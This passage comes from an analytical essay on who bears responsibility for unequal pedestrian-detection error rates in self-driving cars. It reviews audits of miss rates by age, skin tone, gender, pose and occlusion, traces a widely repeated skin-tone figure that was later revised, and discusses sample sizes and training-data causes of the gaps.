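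A planner that ignores risk still distributes it among road users, even though nobody has specified how. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) compares three planners over 2,000 simulated scenarios. The "selfish" planner minimised risk to the autonomous vehicle, the "standard" one did not consider risk, and the "ethical" one took account of the risks to everyone. The ethical planner made road users safer in general, and vulnerable road users especially so. The risk model is imprecise and the simulations produced few accidents, both limitations reported in the paper, but the example is enough to support the second premise for planning. The effect is harder to see in perception and has to be measured, because a detector contains no rule about cyclists or children that an engineer could read.

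Bonnefon and colleagues call a machine an "implicit ethical agent" if its designers constrain it to avoid bad outcomes but it has no ethics of its own and cannot decide between different harms. A detector fits this description, so the people who build it and put it on the road have to make any judgment about its errors.

### Small figures and the limits of sensors

A detector can seem to miss children because of physics rather than design, since no developer chose children's height or the laws of optics. Suppose a detector needs a person to be at least 50 pixels tall in the image. If a 1.75-metre adult appears that tall at 70 metres, a 1.15-metre child has to be within 46 metres.

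But the developers chose the camera. One with 50% more pixels in each direction over the same field of view would bring the child up to 50 pixels at 69 metres and detect the adult at 105 metres, increasing the difference from 24 metres to 36. If the car needs 60 metres to stop, the new camera would still detect the child in time, which the old one did not. A child inevitably looks smaller than an adult at the same distance, but whether that endangers the child depends on the camera, the other sensors and the car's speed.

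Even when no available sensor or training method can close a gap, developers can often reduce the harm it causes. The third premise can therefore still hold, although developers cannot owe anyone an impossible detector. For example, suppose a car registers a child half a second later than an adult, needs another 1.5 seconds to react, and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared. At 40 km/h it needs about 32 metres to stop for an adult and 38 for a child. At 30 km/h it can stop for the child in about 25 metres, less than it needed for the adult at 40 km/h, although the half-second delay remains.

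Developers can also keep the car away from schools at certain hours, or delay its release. All of these measures have drawbacks, such as longer journeys or fewer streets served, and whether the measures are worth those drawbacks is again a value judgment. The third premise fails completely only if no change to the detector, the car's behaviour or the place where it drives would help. That must be rare, since a developer can nearly always make a car go slower.

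### What the developers knew

Blame depends on more than having caused a harm. Douglas (2003), in *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists*, follows the philosopher Joel Feinberg in distinguishing two ways to be to blame for unintended harm. People are reckless if they knowingly create an unreasonable risk, and negligent if they create one unknowingly but through their own fault. In Douglas's example, someone who burns off a field in a dry summer is negligent if it never occurs to them that the fire could spread, and reckless if they realise it could and don't care.

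Applied to group gaps, this gives four cases.

| Gap | What the developers knew at release | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | They wanted one group to bear more risk | Full responsibility for the resulting harm |
| Foreseen | They had measured or expected the gap and accepted it | A duty to justify it; recklessness if the risk was unreasonable |
| Foreseeable | They had not looked, but careful developers would have | Negligence if the risk was unreasonable |
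| Unforeseeable | No reasonable test would have revealed it | No blame for the release, but a duty to watch for such gaps and act on them |

Designers probably rarely intend unequal error rates. Even the designers of a "selfish" planner intend to protect passengers, not to endanger pedestrians, though they foresee the added danger as a side effect.

When developers have measured a gap and accepted it, whether that decision is defensible depends on their reasons. Douglas contrasts speeding through a city to get an injured person to hospital with speeding for fun. One company might accept a higher miss rate for children for a few months because the only immediate fix would cause hundreds of false alarms and a better sensor is on its way. Another might accept the same miss rate because retraining would delay the launch by two weeks. The second company would find it much harder to defend its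 decision to the parents of an injured child.

If nobody measured the gap, it is a stretch to say that anyone chose it, since people can hardly choose between options they never considered. But the developers did choose to release the car after a particular set of tests, and they can be at fault for leaving one out. How much foresight to expect of them is a matter of judgment. Douglas suggests that this judgment is easier to make for scientists than for the general public, because scientists belong to close communities that routinely discuss the risks of their work. The comparison by Wilson and colleagues dates from 2019 and the audit by Li and colleagues from 2023, and labelling pedestrians on the scale of these studies is well within a car company's means. A developer who releases a pedestrian detector today can hardly claim that a gap between adults and children was unforeseeable.

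A company might be unable to foresee a higher error rate for people who use a new kind of mobility aid. Once a crash or an audit reveals the gap, the company no longer has that excuse, and it has foreseen any gap that its next software update leaves in place.

These distinctions could create a bad incentive. If measuring a gap turns possible negligence into possible recklessness, a cautious lawyer might advise the company not to measure it. Feinberg anticipated something like this and counted "willful blindness" to a risk as a form of negligence. The fourth premise also refers to what developers are able to know, so they gain nothing under it by not measuring.

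### Is harder to detect the same as less valued?

A critic can object that a higher miss rate for children shows only that they are harder to detect, not that anyone cares less about them. This is correct about the threshold, since the implied cost ratio in the earlier example was 9 for both children and adults. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), which concerns algorithms that score people, argues on similar grounds against using equal false-positive rates as a measure of fairness.

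The four premises, however, concern who owes an explanation and do not depend on unequal regard. Unequal regard can also enter at other points, such as when the company decides which problems to fix before launch. One test is whether the company would have released the same car if the figures had been reversed and the car had missed 20% of adults. If not, the company required less evidence of safety for children than for adults, even though it treated their bounding boxes identically. Outsiders can rarely answer this question with confidence, but a company's release criteria may show the answer, for example if they set a maximum miss rate for pedestrians as a whole but no separate maximum for children.

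### When the work passes through many hands

A choice also seems to need someone to make it, and no single person or group makes a detector. One team drives around collecting images, contractors label them, a supplier trains the model, a carmaker sets the threshold, and a regulator may approve the vehicle. Each contributes a little to the gap in error rates, and perhaps none of them could have predicted it alone. Ethicists call this the problem of many hands. Awad and colleagues add that even after someone has shown that a machine's decisions are biased, it can be unclear whether the bias comes from how the machine decides or from human behaviour it learned from.

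It would be unfair to blame annotators, who were paid to draw boxes, for a miss rate that emerged two years later. But somebody approves the car's release and has the authority to delay it and ask for more tests. The fourth premise concerns that decision. If a committee makes it, the company has to answer for it.

The upstream contributors still have duties, and Douglas's work helps identify them. A defence lawyer may keep quiet about a client's past crimes because the legal system gives other people the job of uncovering them. Douglas argues that scientists cannot shed their ordinary responsibilities in this way, because no comparable system exists to take them over. By the same reasoning, a supplier can leave the question of gaps between groups to the carmaker only if the carmaker has accepted the job and has the information to do it. A supplier that provides only an average score for its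 detector has not given the carmaker that information. In her earlier paper, Douglas makes a similar point about scientists who want to leave value judgments to policymakers. They take some risks so early in their research that policymakers never learn of them and cannot weigh them.

### If the car is still safer than a human driver

Suppose a self-driving car's detector misses children more often than adults, but the car still hits fewer children than human drivers do. Delaying the car's release until the gap closes would then lead to more deaths among children as well as adults. This is a serious reason to release the car, and it may sometimes be decisive.

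Even if a car is safer than human drivers for everyone, the gap in safety between groups may not be acceptable. Awad and colleagues imagine two programs that are both safer than conventional cars for passengers and cyclists. Program A reduces passenger deaths by 81% and cyclist deaths by 75%. Program B reduces passenger deaths by 99% but cyclist deaths by only 5%. If Program B were the only alternative to human drivers, it would be hard to justify refusing it. But if the company could equally well release Program A, cyclists could reasonably ask why it hadn't. The comparison with human drivers bears on whether to release a car at all, but the company must also compare its design with others it could have built.

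Total deaths can also fall while one group becomes worse off. A program that killed no passengers and 21 cyclists would save 79 lives in every 100, yet cyclists would be worse off than before. Who benefits matters too. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* notes that a passenger who accepts some risk also gets the benefit of the ride. A child at a crossing usually gets no such benefit and has not agreed to the risk. The paper recommends a set of questions by the risk ethicist Hansson, including whether risks and benefits are fairly distributed.

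### Levelling down

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) warn that enforcing equality between groups can make the better-off group worse off without helping anyone, which they call levelling down. If a company's only rule were that miss rates must not differ by more than 5 percentage points, it could comply by missing 15% of adults instead of 2%, while still missing 20% of children.

The choice of measure can lead to a bad decision even if nobody sabotages the detector. Suppose an update reduces the miss rate from 2% to 1% for adults and from 20% to 15% for children. The gap shrinks from 18 percentage points to 14, but children go from being missed ten times as often as adults to fifteen times as often. A company that looked only at the ratio would reject the update, even though it would make both groups safer.

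A company could close the gap in miss rates between children and adults by detecting adults less well, which would make no child safer. This is a good objection to equality as a target, but a developer can still be held answerable for a gap, because it can respond by improving detection for the group that fares worse. A maximum miss rate for each group avoids the problem better than a maximum difference between groups, since making adults less safe can never help a company meet the limit for children.

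A change that hurts the better-off group is not levelling down if it also helps the worse-off group. Suppose the car's computer can examine small objects more closely only by spending less time on large ones, and that doing so lowers the miss rate from 20% to 12% for children but raises it from 2% to 3% for adults. If the car encounters 100 children and 1,900 adults in a town, it would miss 8 fewer children and 19 more adults. Someone who counts every miss equally should reject the change. A prioritarian, who gives extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off, might accept it. *Fairness in machine learning* lists prioritarianism among the values that decision-makers may build into their decisions. On these figures, the change is worthwhile only if missing a child is at least 2.4 times as bad as missing an adult.

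## Audits of pedestrian detectors on labelled street images

The miss rates in the previous examples are invented, but researchers have been measuring real ones since 2019. They run pedestrian detectors on street photographs and compare how often the detectors find people in different groups. Many detectors and photographs are public, so researchers don't need access to a car or a company's software. Most of the work is labelling the people in the photographs. These audits agree that detectors miss children more often than adults. The evidence on skin tone is much weaker, and researchers later replaced the most widely reported figure with one close to zero.

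### Children and adults

Brandão (2019), in *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, compared 33 detection methods on photographs of people in streets and other urban places. Brandão alone labelled all 589 people, marking 7% of them as children, and included only people who were fairly close to the camera and mostly or fully visible. Of the 33 methods, 27 missed children more often than adults, including the 24 that performed best. The miss rate for children was higher by an average of about 4 percentage points across all the methods and about 7 points among the best 24.

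About 41 of the 589 people (7%) were children, so a single child can shift the miss rate for children by more than 2 points. All 33 methods were also tested on the same children. If several of these children were bending down or half turned away, every method would look worse at detecting children. Brandão's significance test (p = 0.043) treats each method as one observation, so it cannot rule this out. The methods are also old. Nineteen used AdaBoost, a technique that combines many simple rules, and Brandão lists only two as deep neural networks.

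Li and colleagues used a much larger sample, with 19,524 adults and 591 children in 8,311 images from four sets of driving scenes. They tested four general-purpose object detectors, which appear first in the table, and four built to detect pedestrians.

| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | 12.64% | 42.47% | 29.83 | 3.4 |
| RetinaNet | 14.36% | 44.33% | 29.97 | 3.1 |
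| Faster R-CNN | 5.24% | 26.06% | 20.82 | 5.0 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 5.12% | 26.57% | 21.44 | 5.2 |
| ALFNet | 36.62% | 53.47% | 16.85 | 1.5 |
| CSP | 37.74% | 50.42% | 12.68 | 1.3 |
| MGAN | 33.58% | 46.53% | 12.95 | 1.4 |
| PRNet | 44.69% | 61.25% | 16.56 | 1.4 |
| Average | 23.75% | 43.89% | 20.14 | 1.8 |

Every detector missed children significantly more often than adults. When Li and colleagues analysed the four image sets separately, the difference was significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and image set. Chance does not plausibly explain gaps this large. For Faster R-CNN, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate among the 591 children runs from about 22.5% to 29.6%, compared with a miss rate of 5.24% for adults.

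The table also shows that the gap is a poor guide for choosing a detector. CSP has the smallest gap, but it misses half of all children, nearly twice as many as Faster R-CNN. Similarly, Brandão found in a 2019 audit that the most accurate method had almost twice the miss rate for children as for adults, but still detected more children than the next-best method.

The average gap of 20 points probably understates how much more often detectors miss children than adults in the same light. In daytime images the detectors missed 41.25% of children and 18.80% of adults, a gap of 22.45 points. At night they missed 63.20% and 37.72%, a gap of 25.48 points. Both gaps are larger than the average because a smaller share of the children appeared at night, when detectors miss more people of any age. The published percentages imply that 71 of the 591 children, or 12%, were in night-time images, compared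 with about 26% of the adults. If the same share of children as adults had appeared at night, the average gap would have been about 23 points.

Li and colleagues also checked whether the shortage of children in their sample had distorted the result. They removed four-fifths of the adults at random, and the gap barely changed. Removing adults cannot change the miss rate for children, so the check shows only that the adult miss rate was stable. A better reason to trust the result is that it recurs across detectors and image sets. Children had smaller bounding boxes than adults, and the people the detectors missed also had smaller boxes, so body size is an obvious possible cause.

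### Skin tone and the tightness of a box

Wilson and colleagues published the first well-known comparison of pedestrian detection by skin tone in 2019. They tested eight versions of two general-purpose detectors, Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN, on BDD100K, a large set of American driving images. The detectors were trained on a different collection, MS COCO, so their training data included none of the test images.

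The main test used the BDD100K validation set, which contained 387 lighter-skinned and 100 darker-skinned people large enough to label. Average precision was 67.1% for lighter-skinned people and 55.9% for darker-skinned people when predicted boxes had to overlap the labelled ones by at least 75% (AP75). It was 92.0% and 91.4% when 50% overlap was enough (AP50). The detectors found both groups about equally well but drew less accurate boxes around darker-skinned people. An inaccurate box can matter if it puts someone in the wrong lane, but it is a much smaller problem than missing the person.

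In an appendix, Wilson and colleagues repeated the test on BDD100K's much larger training set. The table gives the averages over the eight models, with the figure for lighter-skinned people first in each pair.

| Images | People | AP75 | AP50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation, everyone | 387 and 100 | 67.1% and 55.9% | 92.0% and 91.4% |
| Validation, nobody partly hidden | fewer | 74.6% and 62.1% | 94.9% and 94.8% |
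| Training, everyone | 2,724 and 789 | 62.0% and 62.2% | 90.7% and 93.2% |
| Training, nobody partly hidden | 1,855 and 570 | 68.6% and 65.1% | 94.6% and 95.1% |

The 11-point gap in AP75 disappeared in a set of images with about seven times as many people. Wilson and colleagues considered whether the first result was a sampling error or the two sets of images differed in some important way. They then found that partly hidden people strongly affected the result. When they removed these people, the gap returned, but it was 3.5 points, compared with 12.5 points for the same comparison on the validation images. Partly hidden people cannot explain that difference, because both figures exclude them. Much of the original gap may therefore have been peculiar to the 100 darker-skinned people in the smaller set, though a real difference of a few points in how tightly the boxes fit remains plausible.

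Differences in how people draw boxes could also affect AP75. Wilson and colleagues note that "person" boxes in BDD100K often include an umbrella or suitcase, while MS COCO generally leaves such objects out. A detector trained on MS COCO will therefore draw too small a box around anyone carrying luggage. If one group in a small sample happened to carry more, its AP75 score would be lower for a reason unrelated to skin tone. One of the detectors, retrained on BDD100K, had a smaller gap (6.3 points compared with 9.5), which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

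### The 7.5-point gap that disappeared

The most widely quoted result on skin tone comes from the first version of the audit by Li and colleagues, dated 5 August 2023, in which the average miss rate was 7.52 percentage points higher for darker-skinned pedestrians than for lighter-skinned ones.

Two detectors accounted for nearly all of the 7.52-point average gap. *Children and people with darker skin face higher street risks*, a summary published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that six of the eight detectors performed equally well on both groups. The exceptions were YOLOX, with a gap of 30.71 points, and RetinaNet, with 28.03. Together they made up 58.74 of the 60.16 points summed across all eight detectors, leaving the other six with an average gap of about a quarter of a point.

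In that first version, YOLOX and RetinaNet each missed 38.78% of darker-skinned people. In the revised version, they missed 3.80% and 4.44%, respectively. The average miss rates are now 30.15% for lighter skin and 29.71% for darker skin, a gap of 0.44 points in the opposite direction. The age gap hardly changed, from 19.67 to 20.14 points.

It is not clear what went wrong in the first calculation. Both detectors had a miss rate of 38.78% for the 789 darker-skinned people in the sample, which means each missed exactly 306. That would be a strange coincidence for two different models. In the revision they missed 30 and 35. A fault in processing one batch of images could produce this pattern, but this is a guess. The miss rates for lighter-skinned people also fell, by about 2 to 3 points, so the change affected both groups.

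The old figure had been widely reported before the new ones appeared. King's College London's *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker-skinned pedestrians say scientists* (2023) announced a difference of "just over 7.5%" on 23 August. The Next Web (2023) and Gizmodo's *Driverless Cars Are Worse at Spotting Kids and Dark-Skinned People, Study Says* repeated it two days later. *Greater risk of being hit*, in the Brazilian research magazine Pesquisa FAPESP, gave it to two decimal places. The OECD's *Study Finds AI Bias in Autonomous Vehicle Pedestrian Detection Systems* (2023), an AI-generated entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, described the detectors as "significantly less accurate" for dark-skinned people.

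The revised paper was available by April 2024, and Li and colleagues presented it at a software engineering conference in June 2025. In September 2025 the university's announcement still had the old number, with no correction, and still attributed the gap to training images that contain more light-skinned people than dark-skinned ones. That imbalance may be real, but the revised audit no longer shows an average gap between the two groups.

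The new average of 0.44 points combines two opposite patterns. All four general-purpose detectors missed lighter-skinned people more often, by 1.4 to 3.9 points, and for three of them the difference was statistically significant. Three of the four pedestrian detectors missed darker-skinned people more often, by 1.4 to 3.4 points. With so few darker-skinned people and such high miss rates, these latter differences could be due to chance.

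The two audits appear to use the same people to measure differences by skin tone, so their findings on this are not independent. The audit by Li and colleagues has skin-tone labels for 3,513 people, the same number that Wilson and colleagues labelled in the BDD100K training images. The two audits' results on these images are consistent, with general-purpose detectors scoring slightly better on darker-skinned people at 50% overlap in both the 2019 appendix and the revised paper. This is reasonable evidence against a large gap among pedestrians who appear large and clear in American driving scenes, but it is weak evidence about people further away, whose skin tone nobody could label.

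### Night, rain and other differences between groups

A group can have a higher miss rate because its members appear more often in difficult scenes. Such confounding can also hide part of a gap between groups, as the uneven share of children at night did. *ICON²* (2023) criticises earlier audits of driving scenes for lacking a consistent method to separate skin tone from confounding variables.

The gap in miss rates between men and women depends heavily on light. Across all images, Li and colleagues found miss rates of 20.32% for men and 21.52% for women, which was not a significant difference. By day the rates were almost identical, at 17.24% for men and 17.32% for women. At night they rose to 33.20% for men and 36.57% for women. All eight detectors missed women more often than men at night, and the difference was significant for six of them.

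The pattern is consistent, but the averages do not show its cause. The women in the night-time images may have been smaller in the frame, worn darker coats or stood further from street lamps than the men. To find out, researchers would have to compare men and women of similar size in similar light. The higher miss rate matters to a woman crossing the road at night whatever its cause, but developers who want to reduce it need to know whether to work on small figures, dark clothing or something else.

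The night-time results for skin tone contradict the common expectation that detectors do worse on darker-skinned people. Wilson and colleagues found that one detector had an AP75 of 41.7% for lighter-skinned people at night and 53.2% for darker-skinned people. They warned that the sample contained only 15 darker-skinned people at night, so two or three of them could have changed the result. The revised audit by Li and colleagues had a larger group, about 119 darker-skinned people judging by the percentages, and also found that detectors missed lighter-skinned people more often at night, by an average of 3.16 percentage points.

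The original press announcement had described the opposite, a disadvantage for dark-skinned pedestrians that grew in poor light. Khoshkdahan and colleagues later made a similar mistake, citing the 2019 audit for 2.8% lower precision on darker-skinned people in low light. The 2.8-point difference in that audit covers all times of day, and it reversed at night.

Bad weather is even harder to study with existing images. The average age gap was 21.57 points in rain and 21.28 in dry weather. Every miss rate for children in rain is a multiple of 5%, which implies that the sample contained only 20 children in rain. That is too few to tell whether rain widens or narrows the gap.

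### How many people an audit needs

Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a difference that really exists. An audit with low power can easily miss a real gap, so "no significant difference" in a small audit is weak evidence that no gap exists. If a sample is so small that only large measured gaps reach significance, the gaps that do are often flukes or overestimates.

Wilson and colleagues were unusually open about this. They used a standard formula for the margin of error of an average over n people:

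margin = √(ln(1/δ) ÷ n)

The researchers set δ, the accepted chance of being wrong, at 5%. The margin is then about 17 percentage points for 100 darker-skinned people and about 9 for 387 lighter-skinned people. The measured gap of 11 points is smaller than the two margins combined. The researchers calculated that an audit would need about 12,000 lighter-skinned and 4,000 darker-skinned people to confirm a true gap of 5 points. The margins would then be about 1.6 and 2.7 points, which add up to less than 5. They knew of no academic driving dataset with that many pedestrians who appear large in the images.

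The formula is designed to hold in the worst case, and average precision is not a simple average over people, so these numbers are a rough guide. Comparing miss rates requires fewer people. The next table shows how many people an audit would need in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a gap at the usual 5% significance level, if the detector misses 5% of the group it detects better.

| Miss rate in the worse-off group | Gap in points | People needed in each group |
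|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20 | about 50 |
| 10% | 5 | about 430 |
| 7% | 2 | about 2,200 |
| 6% | 1 | about 8,100 |

The audit by Li and colleagues included 591 children, more than enough to detect a 20-point gap in miss rates and, at this baseline, enough to detect one of about 3 points. Brandão's 41 children were enough to detect only a very large gap between a single detector's miss rates for children and adults. As detectors improve, the remaining gaps in percentage points will tend to shrink, and audits will need larger samples to detect them. A rise in a group's miss rate from 1% to 2% would double its misses, yet an audit with a few hundred people could easily fail to detect it.

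Testing many models does not remove the uncertainty that comes from using a limited set of people. Wilson and colleagues trained one detector ten times and reported how much the results varied, but they emphasised that this captured only the randomness of training. The ten runs could not show how the results would differ with 100 other people. People in the same photograph also share lighting and camera settings, so 20 people in one crowded scene provide less information than 20 people in separate scenes.

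### Pose and hidden limbs

Automatic labelling can produce much larger samples. In September 2025, Khoshkdahan and colleagues published an audit of 194,909 pedestrians in images from 31 European cities. The dataset already recorded the direction each person faced and the position and visibility of 17 points on the body, such as the knees and elbows. The researchers used these positions to calculate automatically whether someone's legs were together or apart and whether an elbow was bent. They tested five pedestrian detectors and three versions of YOLOv12, a general-purpose detector released in 2025.

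At a confidence threshold of 0.25, the detectors missed an average of 22.5% of pedestrians. The miss rate was 6.8 percentage points higher for people with their legs straight and close together than for people whose legs were apart or bent. Khoshkdahan and colleagues treat the first posture as a rough sign that someone is standing still, for example while waiting at a crossing. The miss rate for people seen from the side was 6.3 points higher than for people seen from behind and 3.0 points higher than for people facing the camera. This weakness is dangerous because someone crossing in front of a car usually appears from the side.

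The miss rate was 4.9 percentage points higher for people with straight elbows than for those with bent elbows, even though three-quarters of the people had straight elbows. An audit therefore cannot assume that a detector will do worse on the group with fewer examples.

Hidden body parts had a much larger effect. The miss rate was 21.1 points higher on average when an ankle, knee or hip was hidden, 12.2 points higher for a wrist, elbow or shoulder, and 4.7 points higher for an eye, ear or the nose. Detectors perform fairly well when a person's face is hidden but badly when a car hides the legs. The increases for different body parts can't be added together, because a parked car that hides someone's ankles often hides the knees too.

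With nearly 200,000 people, even trivial differences become statistically significant, so Khoshkdahan and colleagues also reported Cohen's h, a measure of the size of a difference that does not depend on the sample:

h = 2 × (arcsin √p₁ − arcsin √p₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and the angles are in radians. The formula gives more weight to differences near zero. A rise from 5% to 10% gives an h of 0.19, while a rise from 45% to 50% gives only 0.10. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. The average h was 0.16 for the legs, 0.12 for the elbows and 0.15 for the view from the side compared with the back, so these are small effects. For a hidden ankle it was about 0.55.

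Unlike the age gap, the posture gaps do not seem to depend much on how large people appear in the image. When the researchers included only people more than 110 pixels tall, every gap stayed in the same direction, and the average gaps for posture and view changed by less than 1.5 points.

Their dataset has no age labels, so the audit cannot test whether posture helps explain why detectors miss children. Brandão suggested in 2019 that it might, because children run, sit and bend down more than adults do. Khoshkdahan and other researchers also presented a method called Fair-ped in 2025. It evaluates fairness across visible characteristics using CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Such methods could add missing labels with little effort, although their own mistakes might differ between groups.

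### People whom the audits leave out

None of these four audits gives a miss rate for wheelchair users or for people with walking frames, crutches or white canes. Li and colleagues say future audits should consider disability, but they left it out of their own because labellers cannot identify it consistently in images from a vehicle's camera. That is true of many disabilities, but a wheelchair or walking frame is often easier to recognise than a person's age.

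The greater difficulty may be finding enough examples. If one pedestrian in 500 uses a wheelchair, a sample of 20,115 people, the size used by Li and colleagues, would contain about 40 wheelchair users. Even if a detector found all 40, its true miss rate could be as high as 7%. Researchers would have to search for images of wheelchair users instead of relying on images of ordinary traffic.

Auditors would also need to decide what a pedestrian's box should include. Suppose a labeller draws a box 80 pixels wide and 100 tall around a woman and her wheelchair, and the detector draws one 50 pixels wide and 100 tall around the woman alone. If the smaller box lies entirely inside the larger one, the overlap is 62.5%. She counts as detected under the usual 50% rule but as missed under a 75% rule, even though the detector has found her.

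The results on posture do not show whether detectors miss wheelchair users more or less often than other pedestrians, so this has to be measured directly. Wheelchair users have bent knees and often bent elbows, which were associated with lower miss rates in the 2025 audit. But the chair can hide the hips and legs, which was associated with much higher miss rates. Their overall shape also differs from that of the standing and walking people who make up most training images.

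### From photographs to moving cars

All of these audits tested research models. Jie Zhang, who worked on the audit by Li and colleagues, argued in the university's announcement that carmakers "are running into the same issues of bias", because they usually build on the same open-source systems. This is plausible for difficulties that many detectors share, such as detecting small figures. But companies do not publish the details of their detectors, and they can train them on their own images and combine cameras with lidar. Brandão warned that the bias in real driving would most likely differ from the measured bias for this reason, and added that lidar data could have biases of its own. The revision of the skin-tone figure is a further reason for caution, because anyone who had applied the original number to cars on the road would have repeated an error about the research models themselves.

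A car may also use a different confidence threshold from the audit, which can change a gap considerably. Khoshkdahan and colleagues further trained the smaller version of YOLOv12 on pedestrian images. When they counted every box it produced, however low the score, it missed people seen from the side 1.6 percentage points more often than people seen from behind. The gap grew to 7.9 points at a threshold of 0.25 and 11.5 at 0.75, because the detector had drawn boxes around most of the people seen from the side but had given many of those boxes low scores.

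The size filters that make people easier to label also affect an audit's results. Wilson and colleagues set a minimum of 10,000 pixels, which is the size of, for example, a person 200 pixels tall and 50 wide. People who appear that large are usually close to the car. An audit limited to them could find equal miss rates even if one group were much harder to detect at the distance where the car should begin to brake.

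Finally, single photographs cannot show how a detector's misses are distributed over time. In the audit by Li and colleagues, Faster R-CNN missed 26% of the children. It might miss each child in about a quarter of frames, in which case a tracker could fill most of the gaps, or it might miss about a quarter of the children in every frame. Only video that follows each child as the car approaches can distinguish the two cases.

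## Experiments on training data and other causes of unequal error

A detector learns from street images in which annotators have drawn a box around each person. A training program compares the detector's output with those boxes, calculates a penalty for the errors, called the loss, and adjusts the model to reduce the average loss. The average normally gives every box the same weight. This is a rule about people, even if nobody thought of it as one, because it makes a group's weight in training depend on how often its members were filmed.

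A training set might contain 97% adults and 3% children, close to the mix in the audit by Li and colleagues. Suppose the model has room for only one of two adjustments, one that lowers the miss rate for adults by 0.1 percentage points or one that lowers the miss rate for children by 2 points. The first reduces the overall miss rate by 0.97 × 0.1 = 0.097 points, and the second by only 0.03 × 2 = 0.06 points. Training therefore favours the adjustment for adults, even though the other would help each child twenty times as much as this one helps each adult. Training would favour the adjustment for children only if it lowered their miss rate by more than about 3.2 points, or if each child's box had more than about 1.6 times the weight of an adult's.

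Training losses used in practice are more complicated because they also penalise low scores and badly placed boxes. A large model can often make both adjustments, and then equal weights do no harm. Experiments are needed to measure how much of a gap comes from the weights.

Wilson and colleagues point out that the common explanation "too little data" mixes up two problems. A small group gives the model less evidence to learn from, and it also gets less emphasis during training. Adding new images of the group helps with both, but weighting the existing images more heavily helps only with the emphasis.

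### Who is in the training images

Developers often cannot look up how many children or wheelchair users their training images contain. BDD100K, the American driving dataset that Wilson and colleagues used, has 70,000 training images with boxes, but its most specific label for a pedestrian is "person". MS COCO, a general photo collection used to train many detectors, contains 262,465 people. Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake note in *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) that the exact make-up of this group is unknown.

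A classifier can estimate the missing numbers, but its mistakes distort the count. Suppose it recognises 80% of children, mistakes 3% of adults for children, and reports that 5% of the people in a dataset are children. The true share is about 2.6%, because more than half of the people it labels as children are adults. *Fairness is in the details* (Lafargue, Claeys and Loubes, 2025) presents a statistical test that allows for such errors. The test repeatedly changes some of the predicted labels at random, in line with the classifier's known error rates, and uses the median result. It was developed on photographs of faces, which are much easier to classify than distant pedestrians.

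### Six causes and how to test for them

A shortage of training images is one of several possible causes of a gap in error rates. Each cause can be tested separately by changing it while holding the others constant.

| Possible cause | Test |
|---|---|
| Too few examples | Train on more and more images of children, and see whether their miss rate keeps falling |
| Low weight in the loss | Keep the same images, and raise the weight on children's boxes |
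| Hard images | Compare children and adults with the same height in pixels, contrast and visibility |
| Poor labels | Have careful annotators redo a sample of the boxes, then retrain the detector |
| Limits of the sensor | Train the same model on images of the same scenes from a sharper or different sensor |
| Model compression | Measure each group's miss rate before and after engineers shrink the model |

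Adding images of children also raises children's total weight in the training loss, so a simple version of the first test cannot separate the effect of more examples from the effect of more weight. If developers double the number of children and halve the weight of each child's box, the total weight stays the same, and any improvement must come from the extra examples.

Poor labels can teach a detector to miss people. If annotators often leave out children half hidden behind parked cars, training treats a correct detection of such a child as a false alarm and penalises it. Adding more images with the same omissions would reinforce the error.

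### Noise, bias and variance

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, offer a more general way to sort the causes. They split each group's error rate into three parts:

error = noise + bias + variance

Noise is the error that even the best possible model would make with the available inputs. If a crouching child and a bin look identical in a dark image, no software can tell them apart using only that image. *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (2022) describes noise as the error that arises when the same input can have different correct labels.

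Bias and variance are defined across many models trained on different random samples of the same size. Bias is the error that occurs when the models' majority decision differs from the best possible decision. It can arise when a model is too simple to fit both groups. Variance is the error that occurs when individual models depart from the majority because of which images they learned from.

The gap in error between two groups is the sum of their differences in noise, bias and variance. More examples reduce variance, a more flexible model can reduce bias, and only new kinds of measurement reduce noise. Chen and colleagues prove that if two groups differ in noise, no model can give them equal expected error rates unless it receives new information or has more bias or variance than the best possible model. Without new information, developers would therefore have to close such a gap by making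 the model less accurate for the group with the lower error rate.

Chen and colleagues tested the approach on 32,561 census records, with a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year. It missed 38.8% of the men who did and 44.8% of the women. When the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people, the gap in miss rates shrank by 40%. From the fitted curves, they estimated that a gap of about 4 percentage points would remain even with unlimited data of the same kind. In a test on book reviews, they estimated that more examples from the less represented gender might close the gap completely. Group size did not reliably predict accuracy. In a model that predicted deaths in intensive care, white patients made up 71% of the data but did not have the lowest error rate.

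Of the three parts, variance is the easiest to measure. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) explains that noise and bias are defined by comparison with the best possible classifier, which researchers usually don't have. To measure variance, a company could train ten detectors on different random halves of its images and test them all on the same children. If five of the ten find a particular child, the outcome depends on which images the detector saw, and more images should help. If all ten miss the child, the cause is more likely to be bias or noise.

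### How errors fall as a dataset grows

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, propose a formula for how a group's error depends on the training data:

error ≈ σ² ÷ n_gᵖ + τ² ÷ n^q + δ

Here n_g is the number of examples from the group, and n is the total across all groups. The first term is the error that only examples from the group can reduce. Examples of children, for instance, might teach a detector their proportions and how they move. Examples from any group reduce the second term, since a picture of an adult also helps a detector learn what legs and coats look like. The constants σ and τ set the size of these two terms, and the exponents p and q set how quickly they shrink. The last term, δ, is the error that remains however much data of the same kind developers collect.

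The invented figures below illustrate the formula with p and q both set to 0.5, so quadrupling the number of examples halves a term. The detector's initial training data contains 30,000 people, 900 of them children.

| Training data | Children's term | Shared term | Floor | Miss rate for children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 children, 29,100 adults | 10 | 5 | 5 | 20% |
| 90,000 more adults | 10 | 2.5 | 5 | 17.5% |
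| 2,700 more children | 5 | 4.8 | 5 | 14.8% |
| Four times as many of both | 5 | 2.5 | 5 | 12.5% |

In this example, 2,700 pictures of children reduce the miss rate for children twice as much as 90,000 pictures of adults do, but no number of pictures brings that rate below 5%.

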